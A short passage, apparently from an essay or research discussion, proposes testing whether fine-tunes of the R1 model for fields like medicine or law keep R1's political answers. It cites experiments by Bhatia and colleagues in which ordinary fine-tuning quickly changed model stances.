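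A more demanding test would examine fine-tunes of R1 for unrelated work such as medicine or law. If most of them had lost R1's political answers without any training on politics, copying the weights would not be enough to keep values and capability together, and the prediction would fail for ordinary derivatives. This is a real possibility, because ordinary fine-tuning quickly changed the models' stances in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.
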